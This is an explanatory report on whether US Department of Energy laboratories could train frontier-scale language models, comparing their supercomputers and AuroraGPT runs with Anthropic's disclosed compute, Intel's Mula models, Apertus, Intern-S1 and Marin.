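In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations. Outsiders had long assumed that the companies' best models used far more. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that many of the Claude models used considerably fewer, and that Anthropic had confirmed that the totals include post-training.

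If training a model takes a third of the yardstick's computation, Frontier could do it in about 11 weeks and Solstice in five days. This supports Stevens's side of the argument because it removes the easiest objection to laboratory training, that the laboratories have far too little computing power.

But "most" allows for exceptions, and Vladimir_Nesov, a commenter on the same post, pointed out that Anthropic's largest models could still have used more than 10^26. He assumed 3 × 10^26 for Fable 5.0 and guessed 1.5 × 10^27 for the model Anthropic plans to start training in January 2027. These are an outsider's guesses and could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. If they are right, Solstice would need about six weeks to train the first model and about seven months to train the second.

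The low totals also depend on how the companies train their models. Kaplan attributed them to rapid algorithmic progress, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). This means better ways of choosing data, designing models and running the training, most of which the companies keep secret. Vladimir_Nesov estimated that the methods new in 2026 were equivalent to about a threefold increase in computing. Without them, a laboratory would need the full 10^26 operations to train a model that Anthropic could train with a third as many, and Frontier would again need 230 days. Kaplan's disclosure therefore suggests that chips, which a laboratory can buy, are less of an obstacle than they seemed, and that know-how is more of one.

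### The computing around the final run

Kaplan's totals cover the training of finished models. They don't cover finding out how to train them, and a developer finds that out by experiment. It tries a change to the data mixture or the design on a small model, tries the promising ones on a bigger model, and throws most of them away. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the relation simply: researchers without computing can't learn which of their ideas work, and computing without researchers has nothing worth running. One version of this, which Tadepalli takes from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, is

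progress in methods ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

Suppose DOE had Solstice and a research staff as good as Anthropic's. By mid-2026, Epoch AI listed Anthropic as the only user of four sites, which together had about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, nearly six times what Solstice will have. If each organisation gave the same share of its chips to research, DOE would improve its methods at about 45 per cent of Anthropic's rate, according to the formula. The formula's exponents are assumed rather than measured, and Tadepalli says his conclusion doesn't depend on them. But it is hard to dispute that DOE would fall further behind every month, even with an equally good staff, unless it could copy what the companies find.

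Some runs also fail. Hardware faults are the milder kind, because the team can resume from the last saved state. Meta's engineers logged 466 interruptions in those 54 days, or about one every three hours. If Solstice's chips failed at the same rate, a run across all 100,000 would stop every half hour or so, and a team that took 20 minutes to restart would lose most of its computing time. A flaw in the training recipe is worse, because it may not show until weeks into the run, and by then there may be no good saved state to return to. A team doing this for the first time shouldn't budget for exactly one run, because that assumes the first attempt will work.

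Developers then use reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which software grades the model's attempts at tasks. Kaplan's data show how much this now matters. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet predicted text about equally well after pre-training but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a very large model that the company withdrew after a few months, did better in pre-training than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. The two companies measure pre-training on different text, so their results are only loosely comparable, but the pattern is the same within each company.

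Peak speed is a poor guide to a machine's performance at this stage. The model writes each attempt one token at a time, and for each token the chips have to fetch the active parameters from memory. Batching many attempts helps, but the arithmetic units still spend much of their time waiting, so a machine gets less done than its exaflops suggest. DOE might have one advantage, because checking a proposed material or reactor design can require a physics simulation. Frontier's 64-bit speed is well suited to such simulations, and few AI companies have much 64-bit capacity. This advantage is untested, however, and simulations are slow compared with the checks companies run on mathematics and code.

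Serving the finished model would take less computing power for a laboratory than for a company with a billion customers. Reading or writing a token takes about two operations per active parameter. Suppose all 40,000 of the laboratories' scientists and engineers each put ten million tokens a day through a model the size of Llama 3.1, which is heavy use but normal for someone running AI agents. The total would be about 1.2 × 10^26 operations a year, roughly equal to one more frontier-scale training run every year, at lower utilisation. Ordinary chatbot use would take a hundredth of that or less. Serving is therefore a weaker reason for DOE to need a million chips than it is for OpenAI.

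### A moving target

The size of the largest single AI site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. A public machine can quickly fall behind at that rate, as Solstice shows. NVIDIA announced Solstice in October 2025 with a "record-breaking" 100,000 Blackwell chips. Epoch AI estimates that SpaceX had switched on the first 110,000 at Colossus 2 earlier that month. Solstice would then have had about two-thirds of the computing power of the largest site in the world. By the following summer, that share had dropped to less than a quarter. It will fall to about 7 per cent if a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, reaches the size that Epoch AI projects for November 2027.

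SpaceX got there by adding to its existing site. Epoch AI records a second batch of 110,000 chips by April 2026 and at least 220,000 more by June, and each addition is larger than the whole of Solstice. Epoch AI expects the site to reach 1,531 megawatts early in 2027. *In ~30 days one single SpaceX data center will have more AI* (Winer, 2026) reports a more ambitious promise from Elon Musk, that the site will roughly double from 1,246 megawatts within about a month.

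A laboratory does not have to match this to train one good model, since a training run of 10^26 operations needs the same amount of computation however many chips SpaceX buys. But it has to keep up to some extent if its next model is to be competitive too. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. DOE typically keeps a machine for five years. If that growth lasted, the computing power sold each quarter would increase nearly 100-fold in that time. Keeping up is expensive. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of the first 110,000 chips at Colossus 2, including the buildings and power to run them, at $9.1 billion. The 2024 Senate bill would have given DOE's whole AI programme $12 billion over five years.

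### The public share of AI computing

Governments and universities once owned most of the large machines that could train AI models. Epoch AI's 2025 survey of AI supercomputers found that the private share of their computing power rose from about 40 per cent in 2019 to about 80 per cent in 2025, leaving the public sector with at most a fifth. The true public share is probably smaller, because governments announce their computers and enter them in rankings, while companies often do neither, so the survey will have missed more private machines than public ones.

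A rougher calculation gives a much smaller figure for DOE. Using Epoch AI's data, Liang (2026) reported in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that some 60 large sites had the equivalent of about 12 million H100s in July 2026, or about 27 per cent of the AI computing in use. That implies a world total of about 44 million. Frontier, Aurora and El Capitan together are equivalent to about 113,000 H100s on paper, or a quarter of 1 per cent of that total. Solstice and Equinox would bring DOE's share to just under 1 per cent, but the world total will have grown by the time both are running.

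A single leading developer is a better comparison for DOE than the world total, because much of the world's AI computing capacity is not used for frontier models. Epoch AI estimated that the five developers with the most computing probably had less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. Google and Meta together owned about a third of the world's supply, but they also use their chips to serve cloud customers and to choose which videos and advertisements people see. A single leading developer might have around a tenth of the world's AI computing, which is still about ten times what DOE would have with Solstice.

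### What would a long run displace?

Training a large model on a shared machine mostly comes at the expense of other people's research. Frontier has about 9,400 nodes, the separate computers that make it up, and users receive their time in node-hours. A run at the yardstick would occupy every node for 230 days, or 63 per cent of the year. It would take 52 million node-hours, enough for about a hundred projects of half a million each. INCITE, DOE's main programme for awarding time to outside researchers, gets about 60 per cent of Frontier's time, so the run would use about as much as the programme awards there in a year across all fields, including astrophysics, climate science, materials and fusion. Training a model the size of Llama 3.1 would take about a quarter of the year.

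Using only a tenth of Frontier would leave the rest for others, but training would still take the same number of node-hours and would last a little over six years, by which time the model would be obsolete. A team can pause training for a day to make room for an urgent calculation, since it already saves the model's state regularly. Pausing would spare the most time-critical work from delay but would not reduce the total node-hours needed.

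Lockwood thought that a trillion-parameter model would take at least twice as much machine time. A mixture-of-experts model of that size might take less, because it has far fewer active parameters. Whether the model would justify the time depends on its value, which he didn't try to estimate. If it saved every user of Frontier a few weeks' work a year, it could in principle make up for the time. But some users would lose their allocations this year for a later benefit that is uncertain, and many of them might have got most of that benefit from a commercial model without giving up anything. The choice is starker for El Capitan, because training a model there would delay work on maintaining the nuclear stockpile.

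A run of 10^26 operations would occupy Solstice for about 15 days, or 4 per cent of a year, which is a much smaller burden than on Frontier, and few users would complain. But Solstice will also be shared. DOE intends to connect it to the laboratories' scientific instruments and use it for energy, security and basic science, as the American Nuclear Society noted. If the experiments, failed attempts and reinforcement learning behind one model took nine times as much computing as the final run, the project would need the whole of Solstice for five months, and other scientists would have to make much the same sacrifice as on Frontier.

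## What have the laboratories trained so far?

The largest language-model training run that a national laboratory is known to have finished used slightly less than a thousandth of the frontier yardstick of 10^26 operations. In that run, Argonne trained a 2-billion-parameter model on a small part of Aurora. Laboratory staff have also run trillion-parameter models, but only for a few steps at a time, to measure the machine's speed. These speed tests are easy to mistake for finished training runs if one reads only the announcements.

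### AuroraGPT's start

In November 2023 several technology outlets reported that Argonne was already training a very large model. Afifi-Sabet wrote in *The GPT to rule them all* that work on a trillion-parameter "ScienceGPT" had just begun on Aurora and could take months. According to the article, the work would use at most 256 of the machine's roughly 10,000 nodes and had so far used only 64. SiliconANGLE's *Intel details supercomputing milestones, upcoming AI chips at SC23* (2023) reported that researchers had run four models at once, each with a trillion parameters. An earlier Fudzilla item said only that the models would have "as many as" a trillion parameters.

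These reports were premature at best. The tests did take place, but Argonne National Laboratory dates the AuroraGPT project from March 2024, four months after the reports appeared. Training a trillion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens, which is very little text for a model of that size, takes 1.2 × 10^25 operations. At the speed Argonne later used for planning, 256 nodes would need about 20 months.

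That month Foster (2024), one of the project's leaders, presented plans for a series of models with 1.5, 7, 13, 70, 200 and 1,000 billion parameters. The most advanced scientific models were due in 2025 and 2026. The funding was modest for such a plan. According to the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility, Argonne paid for the work from its laboratory-directed research and development fund, which a laboratory can spend on its own ideas. Congress had not set up a programme for it. The team obtained time on Aurora through INCITE, as outside researchers do. Eight working groups divided up the work, from gathering data to distributing the finished models, and Stevens was in charge of planning.

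The project's first substantial model, AuroraGPT-7B, has 5.9 billion parameters despite its name. The team adapted the design of Meta's Llama 3, changing the sizes of its inner layers to suit Aurora's chips, and trained it on 2 trillion tokens using 64 nodes. That comes to about 7.1 × 10^22 operations, or 1/1,400 of the yardstick.

Argonne then fine-tuned the model to follow instructions and added several versions to the models it hosts for its own researchers. It also posted at least one version on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, under an account called "argonne-private". That version's page shows 26 downloads in a month and no benchmark scores. Scientists had plenty of other free models of this size to choose from, and Argonne gave them no evidence that this one was better at science.

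### Where AuroraGPT stood in 2026

In August 2026, Argonne's Sam Foreman, who co-leads the training, gave a full account of the project's runs in *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* (Foreman, 2026). The team had finished two models with 2 billion parameters each, one trained on 7.77 trillion tokens and the other on 4.67 trillion. Two attempts at a 20-billion-parameter model were still under way, and the more advanced had covered 605 billion tokens, 13 per cent of the planned total. An 80-billion-parameter run had broken down after 14 steps.

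Two and a half years into the project, Argonne had finished nothing above the second size in Foster's series. It had also gone back to a smaller model, with 2 billion parameters. That model was trained on nearly four times as much text as AuroraGPT-7B and took more computation in total (9.3 × 10^22 operations), so the smaller size isn't necessarily a step backwards. A small model is also a sensible way to test a long training run, but 2 billion parameters is far below the 400 billion the project hoped to reach.

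Foreman reports scores on four standard tests of general knowledge and common sense. On one of them, ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren, the 20-billion-parameter model scored about 69 per cent after training on 440 billion tokens, higher than the two 2-billion-parameter models trained with the same software. Guessing would score about 25 per cent. The model was less than a tenth of the way through its training, so its final score should be higher. But companies stopped using such tests to compare their best models years ago, because nearly all of those models answer almost every question correctly.

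None of the four tests measures whether a model could help a working scientist, and the training text gives little reason to expect that it could. According to *Production Pre-Training at Scale* (Foreman, Nichols and colleagues, 2026), the first 7 trillion tokens of the longest run came from two public collections assembled by the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, and the rest came from public sets of mathematics and code released by NVIDIA. Because all of this text was public, the run can't test Stevens's case for training on the laboratories' own data.

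### The trillion-parameter test on Frontier

Oak Ridge's best-known work on large models is a speed test. Dash, Lyngaas and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models*, wanted to find out how to divide a model among Frontier's AMD chips so that they spend as little time as possible waiting for one another. They have to divide it because a trillion-parameter model needs at least 14 terabytes of memory during training, and each processor on Frontier has 64 gigabytes. (Each chip consists of two processors, which software treats separately. Aurora's chips work the same way, and Intel calls the halves "tiles".)

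The software can divide a model by splitting each layer across processors, which then have to exchange results after every layer, or by giving whole layers to different processors, which leaves some idle at the start and end of each batch. It can also run several copies of the model on different text and average their adjustments. The team tried many combinations and found that splitting a layer works well only among the eight processors within one node, where the connections are fastest.

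With the best settings, the processors reached 38 per cent of their peak speed on a model with 22 billion parameters, 36 per cent on one with 175 billion and 32 per cent on one with a trillion. The team then increased the number of processors training the trillion-parameter model from 1,024 to 3,072. Efficiency held steady when the amount of text in each batch grew in proportion, but dropped to 87 per cent when the amount of text stayed fixed. The second test is harder because each processor has less to do between exchanges.

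Dash and colleagues trained the trillion-parameter model for ten iterations to measure its speed, which at their batch size is about 33 million tokens. Training on 20 trillion tokens, the example in their abstract, would take about six million iterations. After ten, the parameters have barely changed from their random starting values, and the model can't write a sentence. The team wrote that they had no intention of training the models to completion. Oak Ridge has pre-trained complete models, including a family of smaller models for science called FORGE, but Frontier has not produced a usable trillion-parameter model.

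The test is still useful evidence about the machine. At 32 per cent utilisation, all of Frontier would need about 250 days for 10^26 operations, close to the estimate of 230 based on Meta's experience. But the test used only 3,072 processors, about 4 per cent of Frontier, so it doesn't show that the whole machine could maintain that utilisation or keep running for eight months.

Argonne has come closer to using a full machine. In 2025 its researchers ran AERIS, a weather-forecasting model, on about 121,000 of Aurora's 127,000 tiles and sustained 10.2 exaflops, according to the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility. AERIS is a small scientific foundation model, but its developers report that it beats the European weather centre's main ensemble forecast in the medium range and is competitive with Google's GenCast.

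At 10.2 exaflops, Aurora would need 113 days for 10^26 operations, almost twice the 62 days that its rated speed implies. Foster's planning figures give a similar answer, 126 days. Argonne had measured 22.9 exaflops on plain matrix multiplication, less than half the rating, and expected language models to reach 40 per cent of that speed. Aurora could therefore, in principle, do a frontier-scale run in about four months, if a language model ran as efficiently as a weather model and nothing failed during the run.

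### Intel's models on Aurora

The best evidence that Aurora can produce a respectable language model comes from Intel, which made its chips. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues, April 2026) describes a family of models called Mula. All four authors work at an Intel laboratory in India. They wrote their own training software, and they thank Argonne for access to the machine and continued support.

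Intel trained two of the models in full, each on 4 trillion tokens, using 3,072 tiles. Mula-1B is a conventional model with 1.3 billion parameters. Mula-7B is a mixture of experts with 6.9 billion parameters, of which 1.3 billion are active. Because they have the same number of active parameters, each took about 3.1 × 10^22 operations to train, or 1/3,200 of the yardstick. Mula-7B performed much better. It matched Mula-1B's final average score after an eighth of the training, and it scored 47.3 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, while Mula-1B stayed at 25.9 per cent, roughly the score expected from guessing.

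Intel chose this design and training text to compare the result with OLMoE, a model the Allen Institute released in 2024. OLMoE scored 50.5 on MMLU. Over nine tests it averaged 68.5, and Mula-7B averaged 67.0. This small gap is probably due in part to OLMoE having gone through the text 1.3 times instead of once. The two models' scores also rose at about the same pace during training, which is good evidence that Intel's software works correctly, because many errors in such software slow learning without stopping it. Intel nearly reproduced a small open model on Aurora about a year and a half after that model's release.

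The paper also describes a model with 220 billion parameters. Intel stopped training it at 100 billion tokens, a fortieth of what Mula-7B received, because it only wanted to show that the software could handle a model of that size. The model has about 10 billion active parameters, so this training took 6 × 10^21 operations, a fifth as many as Mula-7B's. Intel also ran the model on between 384 and 12,288 tiles and found a scaling efficiency of around 90 per cent, meaning that 32 times as many tiles did about 29 times as much work.

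Scaling efficiency compares a large run with a small one on the same machine, whereas utilisation measures how much of each chip's speed the software uses. Software that wastes most of that speed can still reach 90 per cent scaling efficiency if it wastes about the same share at every size. Intel's figure suggests that a run could expand to 12,288 tiles, a tenth of Aurora, without much loss, but it does not show how fast the run would be.

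The operations for each run, counted with the usual formula, put the models in a very different order from their total parameters:

| Run | Trained by | Active parameters | Tokens | Operations | Share of 10^26 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AuroraGPT-2B, longer run | Argonne | 2.0 billion | 7.77 trillion | 9.3 × 10^22 | 1/1,100 | finished |
| AuroraGPT-20B, larger run | Argonne | 20 billion | 605 billion | 7.3 × 10^22 | 1/1,400 | 13% done in August 2026 |
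| AuroraGPT-7B | Argonne | 5.9 billion | 2 trillion | 7.1 × 10^22 | 1/1,400 | finished |
| AuroraGPT-2B, shorter run | Argonne | 2.0 billion | 4.67 trillion | 5.6 × 10^22 | 1/1,800 | finished |
| Mula-7B | Intel | 1.3 billion | 4 trillion | 3.1 × 10^22 | 1/3,200 | finished |
| Mula-1B | Intel | 1.3 billion | 4 trillion | 3.1 × 10^22 | 1/3,200 | finished |
| Mula-220B | Intel | 10 billion | 100 billion | 6 × 10^21 | 1/17,000 | stopped as planned |
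| Trillion-parameter test | Oak Ridge | 1 trillion | about 33 million | 2 × 10^20 | 1/500,000 | ten iterations |

Llama 3.1 took about 400 times as many operations as the laboratories' largest run. Yet at the speed AERIS reached, the whole of Aurora could perform the laboratory run's operations in two and a half hours, so computer speed can't be the main reason the laboratories' models have stayed small. Part of the explanation is that AuroraGPT is a pilot with an internal budget and never had months on the whole machine. The rest is the difficulties the team met on the share it did have.

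### What went wrong

**Software for non-NVIDIA chips.** Most training software is written for NVIDIA chips, which neither Frontier nor Aurora has. Oak Ridge's team had to translate NVIDIA-specific code into AMD's equivalent, turn off a feature that compiled parts of the program as it ran, and work with AMD's developers to get versions of some essential libraries. When AuroraGPT began, Argonne found only one suitable package that ran on Intel chips at scale, and that package later fell out of maintenance. In 2026 the team moved to a newer one, torchtitan, but has to maintain its own modified copy. The original changes so quickly that Argonne merged in updates 46 times in seven weeks, checking after each merge that a short test run still gave exactly the same numbers.

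The most instructive fault was a rounding error that stopped some of the model's weights from training. Each layer rescales its values using some weights that start at exactly 1. Argonne stored the master copy of all the weights in a 16-bit format in which the next number above 1 is about 1.008. Each training step should have changed the rescaling weights by about 0.000016, so every change was rounded away, and after 17,400 steps they were all still exactly 1. Other weights start near 0.02, where the format's numbers are much closer together, so these kept changing. The model's prediction error therefore fell and the run looked healthy, but its score on ARC-Easy stayed at 27 per cent, close to guessing. Foreman and colleagues fixed the problem by storing the master copy in 32 bits, and they now test their models regularly during training. A company that had already done several large runs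 would probably have known to do both.

**Instability in larger models.** The 80-billion-parameter run failed for a related reason. Foreman's team tried several optimisers, the procedures that turn a model's errors into adjustments, but with one after another, some number grew too large for the 16-bit format within the first 14 steps and the calculation failed. One of these attempts used about 6,100 node-hours. Foreman lists starting with smaller adjustments and capping their size as a remedy, but in August the run was still at step 14. The problem can be solved, since Meta had trained a model five times as large two years earlier, but Argonne has to solve it on different chips, with different software, and without Meta's staff.

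**Failing hardware.** All the nodes in a training run work in step, so one bad node stops the whole run. Foreman and colleagues report that bad nodes killed at least five jobs in two weeks, on runs using 256 or 512 nodes. In a "silent hang", which is harder to notice than a crash, one node stops responding and the others wait for it, so the job occupies the machine without doing any work. The software that passes messages between Aurora's chips ignores the setting that should end such a wait, so a hung job can use up the rest of its allotted time.

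Argonne handles node failures by reserving a few spare nodes and restarting jobs automatically. The team's program kills a job that has printed nothing for half an hour, replaces a node and resumes from the last saved state. It first rescued a real run in May 2026, with nobody watching. Intel built a similar system and added a check for nodes that keep running but produce nonsense. This is progress, and most of it would carry over to a larger machine. But the 20-billion-parameter run uses only 512 nodes, about a twentieth of Aurora. By Foreman's rule of thumb, a job on 16,000 nodes would have 44 failures a day if each node failed once a year.

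**Time limits and scheduling.** A shared supercomputer ends each job after a fixed time, and the job then has to queue again. This suits simulations better than training runs that last for weeks. The 20-billion-parameter run shows how much time this can add. In early June the team described a hang at step 803. By early August the run had reached step 6,010, or 605 billion tokens, after stalling for weeks near step 4,400. At the 17 to 22 per cent utilisation that Foreman gives, 512 nodes should get through that many tokens in two to four days of uninterrupted work, but the run had taken at least two months. With continuous use of the same nodes, Argonne could have finished the whole planned run in two to four weeks.

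INCITE's rules make this harder. The programme favours jobs that use at least a fifth of a machine, or about 2,000 nodes on Aurora, because it exists for work that smaller computers can't do. The easiest way to spread a training run over that many nodes is to give each node its own text, which makes the batches very large. Beyond a certain size, a larger batch no longer speeds up learning, and training becomes less stable. Argonne's batches were already about 50 million tokens on 256 nodes, three times the largest that Dash and colleagues knew of in an open model in 2023. The team can split the model itself across more nodes, but the nodes then spend more time exchanging results.

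Relaxing such a rule, or reserving a block of nodes for a month, would cost DOE far less than buying a new computer, but DOE would still have to decide whose simulations to delay.

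## What have public and non-profit institutions elsewhere trained?

Switzerland's national supercomputing centre faced much the same choice in 2025 and used up to 4,096 of its chips for months to train a language model, Apertus. Training it took about 68 times as many operations as the largest run a DOE laboratory is known to have finished. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Marin, an American non-profit project with ten full-time staff, have also done far more training than the DOE laboratories. None of these institutions' models equals the best commercial models in general use, but the Shanghai laboratory's models beat leading commercial ones on several scientific tests. Training each of those Shanghai models took less than a hundredth of the 10^26-operation yardstick.

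The table counts only the pre-training that each institution did itself, using the usual formula.

| Model | Starting point | Active parameters | Tokens | Operations | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B (September 2025) | from scratch | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 1/16 |
| Intern-S1 (August 2025) | Alibaba's Qwen3 | 28 billion | 5 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 | 1/120 |
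| Intern-S1-Pro (March 2026) | Intern-S1 | 22 billion | 6 trillion | 7.9 × 10^23 | 1/130 |
| Marin 535B (November 2026) | from scratch | 23 billion | 18 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 1/40 |

### Apertus: a scientific machine on loan

Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built the model Apertus with the supercomputing centre CSCS. According to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), the project began after the launch of Alps, a publicly funded machine with about 11,000 NVIDIA GH200 chips, prompted the Swiss to find out whether such a system could handle frontier-scale AI. They also wanted a model that was under public control and whose training respected data owners' wishes. The paper *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) lists three leaders, a core team of 17 and about 70 other contributors, most of them from the two universities.

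Alps is not especially large by DOE standards. Its GH200s have a combined 16-bit peak of about 10.6 exaflops, roughly three-quarters of Frontier's. At 35 per cent utilisation, Frontier could train the 70-billion-parameter Apertus in about two weeks.

The Swiss run took about three months and more than six million chip-hours. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli et al., 2026) describes the run in detail but doesn't give its cost. Renting the chips alone would have cost $12 million to $18 million, assuming a price of $2 to $3 per chip-hour.

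Much of the account describes what the engineers had to change before Alps could keep a long run going. Early runs restarted often, and their speed varied widely even when the settings stayed the same. Storage was one of the main causes. The 63 terabytes of training data sat on a disk system that everyone on Alps shared, so other people's jobs could slow the training. The engineers moved the data to flash storage, which works better when thousands of processes read at once, and sent the model's saved states to the ordinary disks, which are good at writing large files. They thought they had solved the problem until they trained the 8-billion-parameter model, which processed text faster than the large one and so put more load on the storage. Some of the earlier problems then returned.

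Communication between chips slowed down as the team added nodes. The engineers found that small control messages were waiting behind bulk data whenever the network was busy, so they gave those messages their own priority. The fix is now part of the public networking software, and DOE can use it directly because Frontier, Aurora and El Capitan have the same Slingshot network as Alps. The team also combined many small exchanges between chips into fewer large ones, since each exchange has a fixed delay.

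There were also faults inside the nodes. A bug in the Linux operating system kept crashing them during long jobs. Linux's developers had fixed it in 2022, but the newest version that CSCS had approved for Alps still contained it, so the engineers worked around it in NVIDIA's driver. Another fault left old file data in chip memory that the model needed, so CSCS began checking before each job that at least 90 per cent of that memory was free. A faulty compiler library made nearly every large job crash on starting.

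After these repairs, Alps processed about 723 tokens a second per chip on 4,096 chips. That implies about 31 per cent utilisation, close to Meta's with Llama 3.1 and much higher than the 17 to 22 per cent Argonne reports for its 20-billion-parameter run. Chips from different makers are hard to compare, but this suggests a scientific computer can train a large model nearly as efficiently as a company's cluster.

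CSCS also changed how it shared Alps. Its management software lets staff move nodes from one group of users to another by relabelling them, so they could give Apertus extra chips before a deadline, or guarantee it a minimum when other urgent work needed most of the machine. Each training job saved its state shortly before its time ran out, and the next job resumed from there. Apertus had the priority to keep these jobs running one after another, whereas Argonne's runs on Aurora have mostly lacked that priority.

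The project also faced non-technical disruptions. A storm interrupted the lake-water cooling, and teams competing for a supercomputing prize also wanted to use the machine. At one point the project checked so many websites to see whether their owners allowed AI training that internet providers mistook the traffic for an attack.

Reinforcement learning then brought new faults, which grew worse with scale. Programs on the same node sometimes picked the same communication port and failed. The chance of a job failing this way was about 0.6 per cent at small scale but 78 per cent on 256 nodes, until the engineers fixed the problem.

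Hernández-Cano and colleagues call Apertus the leading fully open model, meaning one whose training data and code are public as well as its weights. They report that it rivals or beats some open-weight models of the same size on multilingual tests. Matching those models is much easier than matching the companies' best. The team also accepted constraints that most companies don't. It removed text whose owners had opted out of AI training, even where the opt-out came after the text was collected, and about 40 per cent of the training data was not in English. A DOE model for science would have less need to cover 1,800 languages, as Apertus does, so Apertus may understate what DOE could achieve with the same computing.

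The first version of Apertus handled only text. Version 1.5 added images and audio, according to Swiss IT Magazine's *Apertus 1.5* (July 2026), and Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus* also lists reasoning as a new feature. OpenAI had released its first reasoning model almost two years earlier. Ibrahim (2026) found in *Swiss AI model Apertus one year on* that people had downloaded Apertus more than four million times, but that weaknesses on key tasks still limited its competitiveness.

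### Intern-S1: science on top of somebody else's model

Shanghai AI Laboratory built *Intern-S1* (2025) from existing open models, an approach the Swiss had rejected. It started with Qwen3-235B, an open-weight language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and an open model for images, to save computing power and concentrate on science. It then continued pre-training on 5 trillion tokens, more than half of them scientific, which it had extracted from web pages and PDFs. The *Intern-S1* report names more than 170 contributors but gives no chip count or cost.

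The Shanghai laboratory built Intern-S1 by continuing the pre-training of Alibaba's Qwen3. Alibaba had trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens, which took roughly 4.8 × 10^24 operations. The laboratory added 8.4 × 10^23 operations, only about 15 per cent of the pre-training total.

Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) describes Intern-S1's successor, a scientific model with a trillion parameters. The laboratory built it by expanding Intern-S1 rather than training from scratch, although the result sounds much like what Stevens wanted DOE to build. The team quadrupled the number of experts (the small networks that take turns handling tokens) by copying the existing ones, and the copies diverged as training continued on another 6 trillion tokens. Counting its training of both models, Shanghai did about a quarter of the pre-training and Alibaba did the rest.

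The scientific results are good. These are some of the scores the laboratory published, with two general tests at the end for comparison:

| Test | Subject | Intern-S1-Pro | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciReasoner | reasoning across the sciences | 55.5 | 13.6 | 14.7 |
| Biology-Instruction | DNA, RNA and proteins | 52.5 | 10.2 | 12.0 |
| SmolInstruct | small molecules | 74.8 | 48.2 | 58.3 |
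| MatBench | properties of materials | 72.8 | 53.6 | 64.9 |
| SFE | scientific images and data | 52.7 | 47.5 | 58.9 |
| MicroVQA | microscope images | 63.3 | 60.4 | 69.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | programming | 74.3 | 87.7 | 86.9 |
| AIME 2025 | competition mathematics | 93.1 | 100.0 | 95.0 |

Intern-S1-Pro came first on six of the nine scientific tests but only two of the 12 general tests. Gemini 3 Pro, then Google's best model, came first on the other three scientific tests.

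The widest gaps in scores probably exaggerate the Shanghai model's advantage over the commercial models. Tests such as Biology-Instruction consist of narrow tasks in unusual formats, and the laboratory had trained its model on similar tasks. The commercial models may have scored lower partly because the tasks were unfamiliar. The laboratory also ran most of the scientific tests in a mode without extended reasoning, which would have lowered the commercial models' scores if it applied to them too.

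Comparing Intern-S1 with the Qwen3 model it started from avoids some of these problems. The score rose from 52.1 to 75.0 on MatBench, from 28.7 to 51.0 on SmolInstruct, and from 75.8 to 83.4 on ChemBench, a test of chemistry knowledge and reasoning. Some of the gain came from post-training, so it doesn't show the effect of the scientific text alone. The gain is still fairly strong evidence for Stevens's view of scientific data, and it didn't require pre-training a model from scratch.

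Lockwood expected the next general model to catch up, and he was also partly right. Six scientific tests appear in both of the laboratory's reports. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released a few months after Intern-S1, beat Intern-S1's score on four, though on one by only a tenth of a point. It scored lower on MatBench and on a test of satellite images. The comparison is rough because the test settings differed between the reports, but it suggests that a lead in science can disappear within months in some fields and last longer in others.

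The laboratory compared Intern-S1-Pro with a specialised biology model trained on similar data. Over 21 tasks, the specialised model averaged 39.2 and Intern-S1-Pro averaged 52.5, scoring higher on 17 of them. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which are general models, scored 12 or less on the same set. The specialised data seems to have mattered more than size, but the larger model got better results from similar data. If this holds in other fields, DOE would do best to train an existing large model on its data.

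### Marin: ten people and 768 chips

Marin began at Stanford University in 2024, and its full-time engineers now work for Open Athena, a non-profit. The foundation of Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, and his wife Lori donated the computing for Marin's largest model, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). The announcement doesn't give the gift's value. Marin needed 768 chips for only a few months, but buying that many would cost about $64 million, including buildings and power, at the price Epoch AI put on the first chips at Colossus 2.

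The team got its 768 GB200 chips in mid-July 2026 and started the run in mid-August. Dial (2026) reports in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* that pre-training finished on 5 November, nearly four weeks before the 1 December target. The team had allowed about 25 days for preparing the machine, 80 for training and 15 as a reserve.

In under three months, Marin completed about 34 times as many operations as Argonne's 20-billion-parameter run on Aurora had by August. Marin's whole machine has a theoretical peak of about 1.9 exaflops, against about 2.6 for the 512 Aurora nodes that Argonne used, and the dates imply a utilisation of about 19 per cent, no better than Argonne's. But Marin had its chips to itself, and its software recovered from hardware failures automatically. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, called the run "almost boringly well" behaved, and the staff on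 call didn't need pagers.

In 2025 Marin had only one full-time employee, who tried to keep a 32-billion-parameter model training on borrowed chips that other users could reclaim at any time. Errors jumped repeatedly, and the team had to change the model's design partway through. The run finished after roughly 10^24 operations, more than ten times as many as the largest finished AuroraGPT run. But Hall concluded that one person and spare computing time could not take the project any further.

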